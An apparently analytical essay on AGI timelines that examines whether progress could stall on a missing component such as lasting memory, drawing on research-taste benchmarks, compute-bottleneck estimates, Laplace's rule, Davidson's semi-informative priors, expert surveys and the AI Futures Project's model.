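Recognising success may be the hardest part. TasteVal normally gives models a quick and accurate score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was large but, with only four tasks, not statistically significant.

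The models also did too little to account for random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied from run to run, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This could be a serious weakness when working on a stuck component, because the first real improvement is likely to be small. If the only test is so hard that scores stay near zero despite small improvements, even a careful researcher would miss it.

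Choosing what to work on is a different skill from designing an experiment, and the evidence on it is less favourable to AI. TASTE, a benchmark that Anthropic released in August 2026, tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human researcher and 50 per cent for guessing. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing.

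Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

A company that wants to free a stuck component needs less of this skill because it already knows which problem to solve. Everyone in the industry can name lasting memory as a problem, for example. AI would still have to choose an approach, such as improving written notes, updating the weights during use or building a new kind of network. Nobody has measured how well it makes that choice. *TasteVal* calculates what its trend would imply for the date of superintelligence, but it assumes that the unmeasured parts of research judgment improve as fast as the measured ones, which someone who expects a stall would dispute.

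### When the easy part runs out

The fifth premise has a close counterpart in the economics of AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that depends on two necessary processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each process uses half the computing power, Amdahl's law means that improving only one can at most double overall efficiency. They call the temporary gain a growth spurt and conclude that it stalls unless AI also starts to speed up progress on the other.

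Such a spurt may end early if AI research itself needs the stuck component. If that component is lasting memory, for example, automated research will slow down when it reaches tasks that require it. People could still do those tasks, but only at human speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements and assumes that the share only people can do shrinks as AI technology advances, but a stuck component could keep that share from shrinking.

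If AI research does not require the component, research can keep accelerating without it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy needs. Only the narrow ones must improve for the acceleration to continue. AI might then become superhuman at improving algorithms and still be unable to replace a video editor. That would look like a stall before AGI, even though the effort available for the missing component would keep growing every year.

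### The cost of experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. If the number of experiments limits progress, extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how serious this is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected estimates of staff, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company uses much more computing power per employee when chips get cheaper relative to wages, computing power and employees are probably substitutes.

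Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two reasonable models. When they counted computing power directly, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means researchers can easily make up for a lack of chips. In the other model, they counted how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI models. Such experiments have become more expensive as AI models have grown. The estimated elasticity was about zero, which means extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

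In the earlier example, a component with a 2 per cent chance of being solved each year has an 18 per cent chance over ten years. If labour grows tenfold while computing power stays fixed, and the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 2.58 makes research 4.6 times as fast and raises the ten-year chance to 61 per cent. With an elasticity of zero, research does not speed up and the chance stays at 18 per cent.

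The data are not enough to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio matters little if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the decade, the result for large experiments could be badly wrong.

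For a single component, the size of the necessary experiments probably matters more than the industry average. Meta's researchers could study forgetting in a model with about a billion weights, which takes little compute. Sutton's proposal would require training a new kind of network from scratch. If the network's advantages appear only at full size, thousands of AI researchers would be competing for a few enormous training runs.

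Some experiments also take time that more chips cannot shorten. If the only convincing test of learning on the job lasts six months, researchers can complete at most 20 successive rounds of testing in ten years. More computing power would let them try more designs in each round, but not complete more rounds. A shorter test that predicts the result of the long one would therefore be very valuable, and AI might help find it.

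The usual reply to the argument from computing power is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. TasteVal supports this, since a multiplier of 2.3 is as useful as 2.3 times the chip time. More thinking may have the same effect. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with chip time, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means there may have been no improvement. It also often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment. Models are also getting better at predicting results, and a researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not have to run it. But predictions based on past experiments may be least reliable for the unfamiliar methods that a stuck component would require.

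METR's findings are some evidence that computing power is not yet a tight limit. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived that the length of task AI can complete grows in proportion to computing power, using a model that rules out self-sustaining progress from software alone. Anthropic's capabilities then began to improve faster, though its training compute did not grow any faster. But the two measures differ, and a company that could not buy more chips might run into the limit quickly.

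### Harder ideas

In most fields, each discovery makes the next one harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research works like this, automated researchers would make the easy discoveries quickly and then slow down.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much improvements in AI must speed up AI research to overcome this. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled annually, so each time efficiency doubles, effort must also double to keep up the pace. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, which takes a gain of about 15 per cent per point. They roughly estimate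 the actual gain at 9 per cent per point, which would raise productivity by only about half. Progress would then gradually slow without more people or chips.

The gain per point appears to be rising. *TasteVal* adds that choosing experiments better, a factor Cunningham and colleagues left out, could push the process over the threshold at which progress sustains itself. But this calculation assumes a fully automated company. Progress would not sustain itself if a third of research spending still went to people and more than about 30 per cent went to experiments.

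Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued in 2014 that companies like Intel, with thousands of engineers, had long used their best computers to design better ones, and had made steady but not explosive progress. He also argued that building a mind twice as intelligent may be much more than twice as hard. The usual reply to the first argument is that Intel's computers could do only part of the work, whereas AI might eventually do the engineers' part too. The only good reply to the second is measurement, and the figures of 9 and 15 per cent suggest that Naam was still right in mid-2026.

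These are good arguments against an intelligence explosion, but the fifth premise can fail without one. Researchers only have to solve a single component, and a modest, temporary increase in effort might be enough. If the chance of solving it is 2 per cent a year, making progress two to three times as fast for a decade roughly doubles the chance of success over that decade.

Diminishing returns also work differently on a component where nobody has made any progress. Later improvements to chips took more effort because designers had already made the easy ones, whereas any easy improvements to a stuck component are still to be found. The obvious approaches have failed, though, and each further failure is a reason to lower the estimate of 2 per cent. How much to lower it depends on how different the failed approaches were. If a thousand AI researchers all try small variations of the same method,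 their failures provide much less evidence than failures of a thousand different methods would.

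## How to put the possibility of a stall into a forecast

AGI arrives when researchers solve the last component it needs. Forecasting that date means combining the chances of solving several components and lowering each chance as failures accumulate. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on a few assumptions.

### The latest of several dates

Suppose AGI needs five components that AI still lacks, and researchers have an 80 per cent chance of solving each one by 2040. The chance of AGI by 2040 is then the chance that all five are solved by that date. If the components are independent, this is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. If they are perfectly correlated, so that one advance would solve all five, it is 80 per cent.

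Most real cases are somewhere in between, because some things help or hurt all the components at once. For example, there might be a 60 per cent chance that AI research goes well in general, which would give each component a 95 per cent chance of being solved, and a 40 per cent chance that it goes badly, which would give each a 57.5 per cent chance. Each component's overall chance is still 80 per cent, but the chance of solving all five is now 49 per cent.

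Using the latest of the components' median dates as the median for AGI generally gives too early a date, because AGI needs every component. If there are five independent components, each with a median of 2040, the chance of AGI by 2040 is only 3 per cent. For even odds of AGI by then, each component would need an 87 per cent chance of being ready.

Workarounds raise the chance of success. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of managing without each component that researchers fail to solve, the chance that a given component is solved or bypassed rises from 80 to 90 per cent, and the chance for all five rises from 33 to 59 per cent. Having to solve the components in a fixed order makes the wait longer. If two components each have a constant yearly chance of being solved and take ten years on average, solving both takes an average of about 15 years if work on them starts at the same time, but 20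 if the second has to wait for the first.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 per cent chance of passing each, and so at most a 2 per cent chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied at most a 25 per cent chance of nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent. *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this example to warn that a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that happen.

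The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes at length, describes three errors behind such estimates:

- People multiply the chances they would give each stage today, when each chance should assume that all the earlier stages have already succeeded.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 100 per cent, so every extra stage lowers the total.

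The third error is easy to make with a list of missing abilities. If a forecaster splits each of the five components into two and gives each of the ten parts 80 per cent, the chance of AGI by 2040 falls from 33 to 11 per cent, although nothing about AI has changed. Each part would need about 89 per cent to keep the forecast at 33 per cent.

Yudkowsky recommends never estimating a probability by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. One of his examples was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman estimating the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman answers that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he saw only one realistic route. He admits it is hard to fully imagine how one's views would change after several surprises in a row, but he thinks listing the steps is better than a single guess because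 it makes people consider what could go wrong. Businesses routinely multiply the rates for each step to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, which he says works fairly well.

The comparison with businesses is weaker than it looks, because nobody can measure the components of AGI the way a business can measure each step. But Kaufman is right about the method, since multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account. It is also fairly safe when there are few steps. One contributor to *Forecasting thread AI timelines* in 2020 used three, with chances of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, to get a 25 per cent chance of AGI from roughly the existing methods.

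The argument for a stall is also a chain of five premises, so the same warning applies to anyone who wants to dismiss it. The premises support one another, since a component on which progress has been negligible, for example, is more likely than others to resist future effort. Giving each premise 70 per cent and multiplying as if they were independent therefore makes a stall look too unlikely, at 17 per cent. If the first premise has a 70 per cent chance and each later one has an 85 per cent chance given those before it, the chance that all five are true is 37 per cent.

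*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, which is making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. If five methods each have an independent 30 per cent chance of solving a component, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent. If all five would fail for the same reason, the chance is still 30 per cent.

### What ten years of failure imply

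The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance when one knows only how often something has succeeded or failed. It treats each unit of effort, such as a year of work, as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and starts from the assumption that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. On this assumption the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m failures is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a problem that has resisted n units of effort will resist m more:

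(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After ten years of failure, the chance of failing for another ten is 11/21, or 52 per cent. If AI R&D automation fits ten times all past effort into the next period, that period counts as 100 years of work at the past average rate, and the chance of failure drops to 11/111, or 10 per cent.

Scott Alexander uses a similar rule in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). According to Lindy's law, something that has lasted a given time has even odds of lasting as long again. Nine years had passed since the invention of the transformer, so Alexander calculates a median wait of nine more years for the next advance of that size, with a 25 per cent chance of one within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gets a 25 per cent chance within five years. He expects the real wait to be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown so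 fast. But the next big advance need not be the one that AGI requires. If only half of such advances would solve the stuck component, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and solves it is about 12 per cent.

Laplace's rule also overestimates the chance of success when effort grows quickly. AI research effort has recently tripled about once a year, so each year's effort is about twice that of all previous years combined. The rule then gives any problem that has resisted a lot of effort roughly a two-in-three chance of being solved in the coming year. Too many problems have remained unsolved through several such years for this to be right.

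### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, identifies two problems with Laplace's rule. Before any work has started, it gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent within ten, which is far too optimistic for an ambitious research project. The result also depends on how long an attempt is assumed to last. Changing the length from a year to a month raises the ten-year chance to 99 per cent, while changing it to two years lowers the chance to 83 per cent.

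Davidson's alternative has four inputs:

- the chance that the first attempt succeeds
- how quickly this chance should fall after failures, which he expresses as a number of imaginary past successes (usually one)
- the date when serious work began
- what counts as one attempt

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* explains that the priors are "semi-informative" because they include only a small amount of evidence. If the first attempt has a chance of 1/N and there is one imaginary success, the chance that a problem survives m more attempts after n failures is

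(N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table shows the percentage chance of success for a component where each year of work counts as one attempt.

| Chance in the first year | First ten years, before anyone has tried | Next ten years, after ten failed years | Next ten years, with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91 | 48 | 90 |
| 1 in 10 | 53 | 34 | 84 |
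| 1 in 50 | 17 | 14 | 63 |
| 1 in 300 | 3 | 3 | 24 |

Ten years without AGI should lower an optimistic starting estimate a lot but a pessimistic one very little, because the pessimist expected them. So when someone says that AGI is very unlikely soon because researchers have tried for decades, most of the pessimism must come from the starting estimate. Davidson found that 64 years without AGI could not by themselves justify putting the chance of AGI in the next 16 years below about 5 per cent.

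The last column assumes that ten times the effort counts as ten times as many attempts. To allow for diminishing returns, Davidson prefers to count each 1 per cent increase in total work as one attempt, so that going from 100 to 200 years of work counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Suppose researchers have raised the total work on a component from one year to 1,000, and AI then adds another 10,000. Even with Laplace's optimistic starting point, the chance that the component stays stuck is about 74 per cent by Davidson's count, compared with about 9 per cent if every year of work counts equally. Whether AI research can free a stuck component therefore depends as much on the returns to effort as on the amount of effort.

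Davidson also tried dividing AGI into independent parts while keeping its chance of arriving within the first 100 years at 25 per cent. Adding parts shifted the probability of success from the early decades to later ones. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent with one part to 5.4 with two and 6.9 with 100. However, he assumed only that at least one part remained unsolved in 2020. Someone who knows that several hard parts remain should give a lower figure.

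The framework by design leaves out how close AI already is to AGI, so it can only be a starting point in 2026. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) recounts that many other models start with the computing power AGI might need, and that some then add the effect of automating AI R&D. Such a model would need a separate term for any part of the problem that more computing power cannot solve.

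### A component that available methods cannot solve

With Laplace's rule, or Davidson's basic version of it, enough effort eventually solves everything. Someone who takes a stall seriously should add a second possibility, that available methods cannot solve the component at all. If the starting probability of this is q, and otherwise the component has a yearly chance h of being solved (the hazard rate), then after t years without progress the probability that it is unsolvable by these methods is

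q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − h)^t).

If q is 10 per cent and h is 20 per cent, five failed years raise the probability to 25 per cent. Here is the same calculation for other hazard rates, with q still at 10 per cent.

| Yearly chance if solvable (per cent) | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 13 | 16 | 24 |
| 20 | 25 | 51 | 91 |
| 50 | 78 | 99 | Nearly 100 |

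People who expected a quick solution should therefore worry about a stall sooner than people who expected a slow one. Someone who gave continual learning a 50 per cent chance of being solved each year, and then saw five years of failure, would have to conclude either that it is probably stuck or that 50 per cent was far too high.

Davidson ran a similar calculation for AGI as a whole, starting with a 20 per cent probability that it is impossible. By 2020 that probability rose to 23 per cent if he assumed a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, but to 67 per cent if he assumed 1 in 10. He found the second result implausible and took it as a reason to reject such a high first-year chance, not as evidence that AGI is impossible.

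In the first example, after five failed years, the chance of solving the component in the next ten is 67 per cent. Without the unsolvable state it would be 89 per cent. But "unsolvable" here means unsolvable by available methods, and somebody may invent a new one. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a new method that solves the component at once. The chance that it is still unsolved in ten years then falls from 33 to 20 per cent. A forecast of a long stall therefore needs estimates of how likely the present methods are to fail and how often such new ones appear.

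### An unknown number of missing ideas

The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023) expects a long wait for AGI but does not assume that any one component is unsolvable. He argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that AGI will come from combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, many of which depend on earlier ones. He thinks people still lack some of these ideas but is very unsure how many.

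He suggests representing this with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution gives the time until a fixed number of events have happened, if they occur at random at a steady average rate. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, so the forecaster uses a distribution for each possible number and averages them. Suppose a necessary idea arrives every ten years on average, and one, two, five and ten missing ideas are equally likely. The chance of having them all, in per cent, is as follows.

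| Missing ideas | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 98 | Nearly 100 |
| 2 | 59 | 91 | Nearly 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 37 | 97 |
| 10 | Nearly 0 | 1 | 54 |
| Average | 38 | 57 | 88 |

The average gives AGI a fair chance of coming soon and also a long tail of late dates. If 20 years pass without AGI, the probability that only one idea was missing drops from 25 to 5 per cent, while the probability that ten were missing rises to 40 per cent. The chance of AGI in the following 20 years is then 30 per cent, down from 38. (Someone who could recognise each idea as it arrived would learn much more than someone who only noticed that AGI had not.)

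Benson-Tilsen would then stretch or compress the timescale according to how many people are doing original research. He doubts that AI's rapid growth will compress it much. Carl Shulman argues that the chance of AGI per year is unusually high because computing power is quickly passing many of the levels that AGI might require. Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument works only if every necessary input is growing, and that original thinking about intelligence is growing far more slowly than computing power. He says many new researchers extend existing ideas, and that adding people hardly speeds up ideas that have to come one after another.

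He made that argument in 2023, before AI could do research. Copies of an AI system can work on successive ideas faster than people can, so his point about extra people may not apply to them. This leaves open whether AI systems can have the ideas at all.

### Choosing the starting numbers

Davidson chose the chance of AGI in the first year by comparing it with other ambitious projects. He listed 11 successful projects in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. He also estimated from data on well-known mathematical conjectures that an open one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. From these and other comparisons he chose a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, though he calls all the arguments weak. The list of projects includes only successes, and the figure for conjectures describes human mathematicians and is far too low for 2026.

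A single component should be easier than the whole of AGI, so its starting chance should be higher. With one imaginary success, a first-year chance of 1 in N implies even odds of a solution within N − 1 years, which makes the starting chance easier to choose. Someone who thinks a problem like continual learning has even odds of a solution within 30 years of serious work should start with a chance of 1 in 31.

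The forecaster must then decide when serious work began. If it began in 1989, when psychologists described catastrophic forgetting, there have been about 37 failed years, and the chance of a solution in the next ten is 13 per cent. If only the past year of large-scale work counts, the chance is 24 per cent. If effort is ten times greater and every year of work counts equally, the chances rise to 60 and 76 per cent. The amount of future effort matters much more here than the starting date.

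The probability that available methods cannot solve a component is harder to choose, because there is no good list of such problems. Davidson's central estimate includes a 10 per cent probability that AGI as a whole is impossible, a figure he says he set by intuition. It would be a mistake to apply the same 10 per cent to each of five components, because if they are independent, that implies a 41 per cent chance that at least one is unsolvable. An overall probability of 10 per cent allows only about 2 per cent for each component.

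The forecaster should choose the starting number without considering the failures so far. If someone is pessimistic about memory because GPT-5 scored zero, and then lowers their estimate again because of that zero, they have counted the same evidence twice. Starting from explicit numbers also makes a forecast less dependent on mood and company. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski admits that his median for superintelligence has been decades away after talking to some colleagues and only years away after talking to others.

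### Components nobody has named

During a debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, an audience member compared AI progress to whack-a-mole. Whenever Benson-Tilsen named a shortcoming of language models, Demski could suggest a way around it. The audience member argued that Demski should expect more shortcomings that nobody had noticed yet.

Demski replied that researchers trying to make AI more capable can try again each time they fail, so they don't have to foresee every obstacle. He added that AI may become good enough to take over the search for solutions while it still has basic weaknesses. Both replies are reasons to expect delay instead of a permanent halt, but they don't justify assuming that the list of obstacles is complete. Lasting memory, for example, still seemed to be missing after o3 solved the first ARC-AGI puzzles.

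A forecaster can include unnamed components by estimating how many there are. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of none, a 30 per cent chance of one and a 30 per cent chance of two, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being solved by the target date. The chance that they cause no delay past that date is

0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7², or 76 per cent.

If the known components have an 80 per cent chance, this lowers the total to 61 per cent. The 70 per cent should be lower for obstacles that researchers will discover only late in the period, since that leaves less time to work on them.

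This allowance can easily become too large. Kaufman's first cryonics estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure. A forecaster who allows for unknown obstacles should also allow for unknown workarounds.

### Observations that should change the estimate

An observation should change the forecast only if it is more or less likely when the component is stuck than when it is solvable. The numbers below, invented for illustration, start from a 25 per cent probability that available methods cannot solve lasting memory.

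| What happens in the next year | Chance if solvable (per cent) | Chance if stuck (per cent) | New probability that it is stuck (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small gain in lasting memory that others can repeat | 60 | 5 | 3 |
| No such gain | 40 | 95 | 44 |
| A well-funded attempt with a new design fails | 70 | 98 | 32 |
| Another record in programming | 95 | 95 | 25 |

A small, reliable improvement in the component itself would change the estimate most. Demski gives an example from the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. By changing the models' design and repeating the data, they roughly matched GPT-2, which had learned from far more text. This persuaded him that language models probably don't inherently need so much data, although GPT-2 was very weak by later standards.

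A weak version of an ability can also give false reassurance. Benson-Tilsen warns that a paper may achieve some form of an idea that is still far from the general form AGI needs. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, but he thinks the self-play of children and of evolution is much richer. A gain on a test of remembering trivia should therefore count for less in a forecast than a gain on a test of learning a job.

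*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, lists signs that AGI could be only a few years away. They include growing spending on data centres, AI agents that work for hours, wider adoption, and success at tasks without clear right answers. Another is at least one breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models, preferably one that enables continuous learning. By December 2026, agents work for hours and spending has grown enormously. Both are good signs of fast progress in general, but they would probably have happened even if work on lasting memory had stalled. Of the signs listed, the breakthrough in continuous learning is the one that would distinguish such a stall from continued progress.

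Progress elsewhere does matter for the fifth premise, because it shows how much effort AI can add to the search. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that much depends on whether AI research mainly requires many small improvements, which current models may manage, or rare new ideas, which they had not yet shown they could produce. An AI system that produced a new idea as important as the neural network would greatly weaken the case for a long stall, even if the idea had nothing to do with memory.

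More AI research would also make failure more informative. Suppose AI did ten years' worth of work on lasting memory in a single year and achieved nothing. Suppose also that, if available methods can solve the problem, each year's worth of work has a 20 per cent chance of doing so. The failure would then raise the probability that available methods cannot solve it from 25 to 76 per cent. If much of the work were duplication, so that it counted as only 3.2 years, the probability would rise to 41 per cent.

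## What published forecasts and surveys imply about a stall

Published forecasts of AGI rarely include a probability that progress on some component stalls. Most do give some chance that AGI comes very late or never, which includes the chance of a long stall. It is only an upper limit on the probability of such a stall, because AGI could also be late for other reasons.

### The expert panel's last 20 per cent

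The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel about AI every month. *Introducing LEAP* says the panel's experts include top-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, policy specialists and key technical staff at the leading AI companies. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them about AGI by its strict standard, under which AI must beat top professionals at nearly all non-physical work without costing much more than they do. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

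The 2050 date assumes AGI arrives this century, so each probability attached to a date has to be multiplied by 0.8. This means 2050 is not the year by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 (per cent) | Overall chance (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25 | 20 |
| 2050 | 50 | 40 |
| 2065 | 75 | 60 |
| Before 2100 | 100 | 80 |

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent around 2057. (This is approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median expert's own product.)

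The table also implies a yearly chance of AGI, given that it has not yet arrived. This chance rises from under 2 per cent before 2039 to nearly 3 per cent in the middle of the century, then drops to about 2 per cent after 2065. If AGI has not arrived by 2065, the chance that it arrives before 2100 is only about even. Forecasters who treat a long failure as a sign of an obstacle, as in the mixture of solvable and unsolvable components, would be expected to give a falling chance, but the panel's answers are too coarse to show that its members reasoned this way.

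The 20 per cent chance of no AGI before 2100 covers everything that could prevent it, including a worldwide ban, a catastrophic war and a part of the problem that resists effort. It also covers cases where the technology exists but does not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's conditions. An AI that could do all the work at six times the cost of human labour would not count, nor would one that its developer never sold. The question was whether most panellists would agree that AGI exists, so the forecast is about opinion as well as technology. The institute had to revise its first report on the panel after critics found an error connected with this kind of question.

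Part of the 20 per cent chance of AGI between 2065 and 2100 may also come from scenarios in which progress stalls and then resumes. For example, the difficulty of giving AI lasting memory could stall progress from 2030 to 2070, and AGI could still arrive before 2100.

The institute asked the panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the results leaves out the answers. The experts' figures imply an 80 per cent chance of no AGI by 2039, and the answers might show how much of that chance comes from obstacles in research.

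### What 76 per cent of researchers doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

That is an opinion about one method, so it supports a stall less strongly than it seems to. As AIMultiple points out, the survey did not ask for a date. The question about scaling also did not cover whether another method would work. A researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI in five years could have answered "very unlikely", and so could one who thought AGI impossible. Sutton, for example, thinks no amount of training before release will be enough, but he says forgetting can be cured.

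What counts as "current approaches" also changes over time. Scaling failed on the first ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, but o3 soon beat them with a new method. The survey is therefore decent evidence that many researchers think something is missing, but almost no evidence of how long it will take to find.

### How the AI Futures Model gets from trends to dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within two years. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* describes the group's three-stage forecasting model, in which AI first automates programming, then "research taste" (the skill of choosing what to try next), and then speeds up its own improvement.

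The model tracks effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and converts it into abilities. Three milestones matter here:

- An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world.
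- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it the closest of the three to AGI.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives a simplified way to estimate when the first milestone, an automated coder, will arrive. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helps run the project, estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the milestone in spring 2028. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would be early 2030.

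This calculation would not hold if part of the work resisted automation. If engineers had to keep doing 6 per cent of their present work themselves, Amdahl's law would limit the uplift to about 17, below the 20 assumed here. An uplift of 2 today is compatible with either reaching 20 or stalling before it.

The full model excludes that possibility for programming. It assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100 per cent, so that the curve reaches 100 per cent at some finite level of ability. The stated reason is that a ceiling of exactly 100 per cent would unrealistically leave some important tasks to people forever. The assumption may well be right for programming, but early data could not confirm it. Suppose one curve has a ceiling of 105 per cent, so that AI can eventually do every task, and another has a ceiling of 95 per cent, so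 that it never can. When each curve is a quarter of the way to its ceiling, AI can do about 26 per cent of tasks on the first and 24 per cent on the second.

A stuck component could also enter the model in other places. The model allows for a long tail of difficult coding tasks, which would delay full automation, and it ties progress on training data to progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, another co-author, suspects that modelling data separately would push the dates back a little, at least if AI-generated data proves hard to rely on. Their colleague Brendan Halstead suggests that "epistemics and alignment", roughly a model's judgment about what is true and its reliability in doing what people want, might be a complement to technical skill. If epistemics and alignment improved more slowly, the uplift trend would slow too.

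For reasons like these, Halstead lowered the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent, and its nearly 90 per cent chance by January 2035 to 80 per cent. His remaining 20 per cent, the chance of no automated coder by January 2035, is more informative about technical obstacles than the panel's 20 per cent because his group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. His figure still includes the possibility of slow progress and of mistakes in the model.

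A missing component such as lasting memory might matter more after programming is automated, and Halstead's adjustment makes a long stall in that period less likely. For each simulation, he randomly picks a maximum time from an automated coder to an AI that beats top experts: two years, five years, ten years or no limit. The wait therefore cannot exceed ten years in three quarters of the simulations. He adds these limits because AI would also automate the design and production of hardware, which the model leaves out. That is a good reason to expect more computing power, but it helps only if the missing component improves with it.

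### From 2032 to 2027 in eleven months

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved a long way during 2026. The first two rows below are medians for an automated coder, from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last two are for a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, so the change is larger than the dates suggest.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
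| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The first change came mostly from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, and revised that to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. He based that cut on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on a measurement.

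METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the November change. From it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028.

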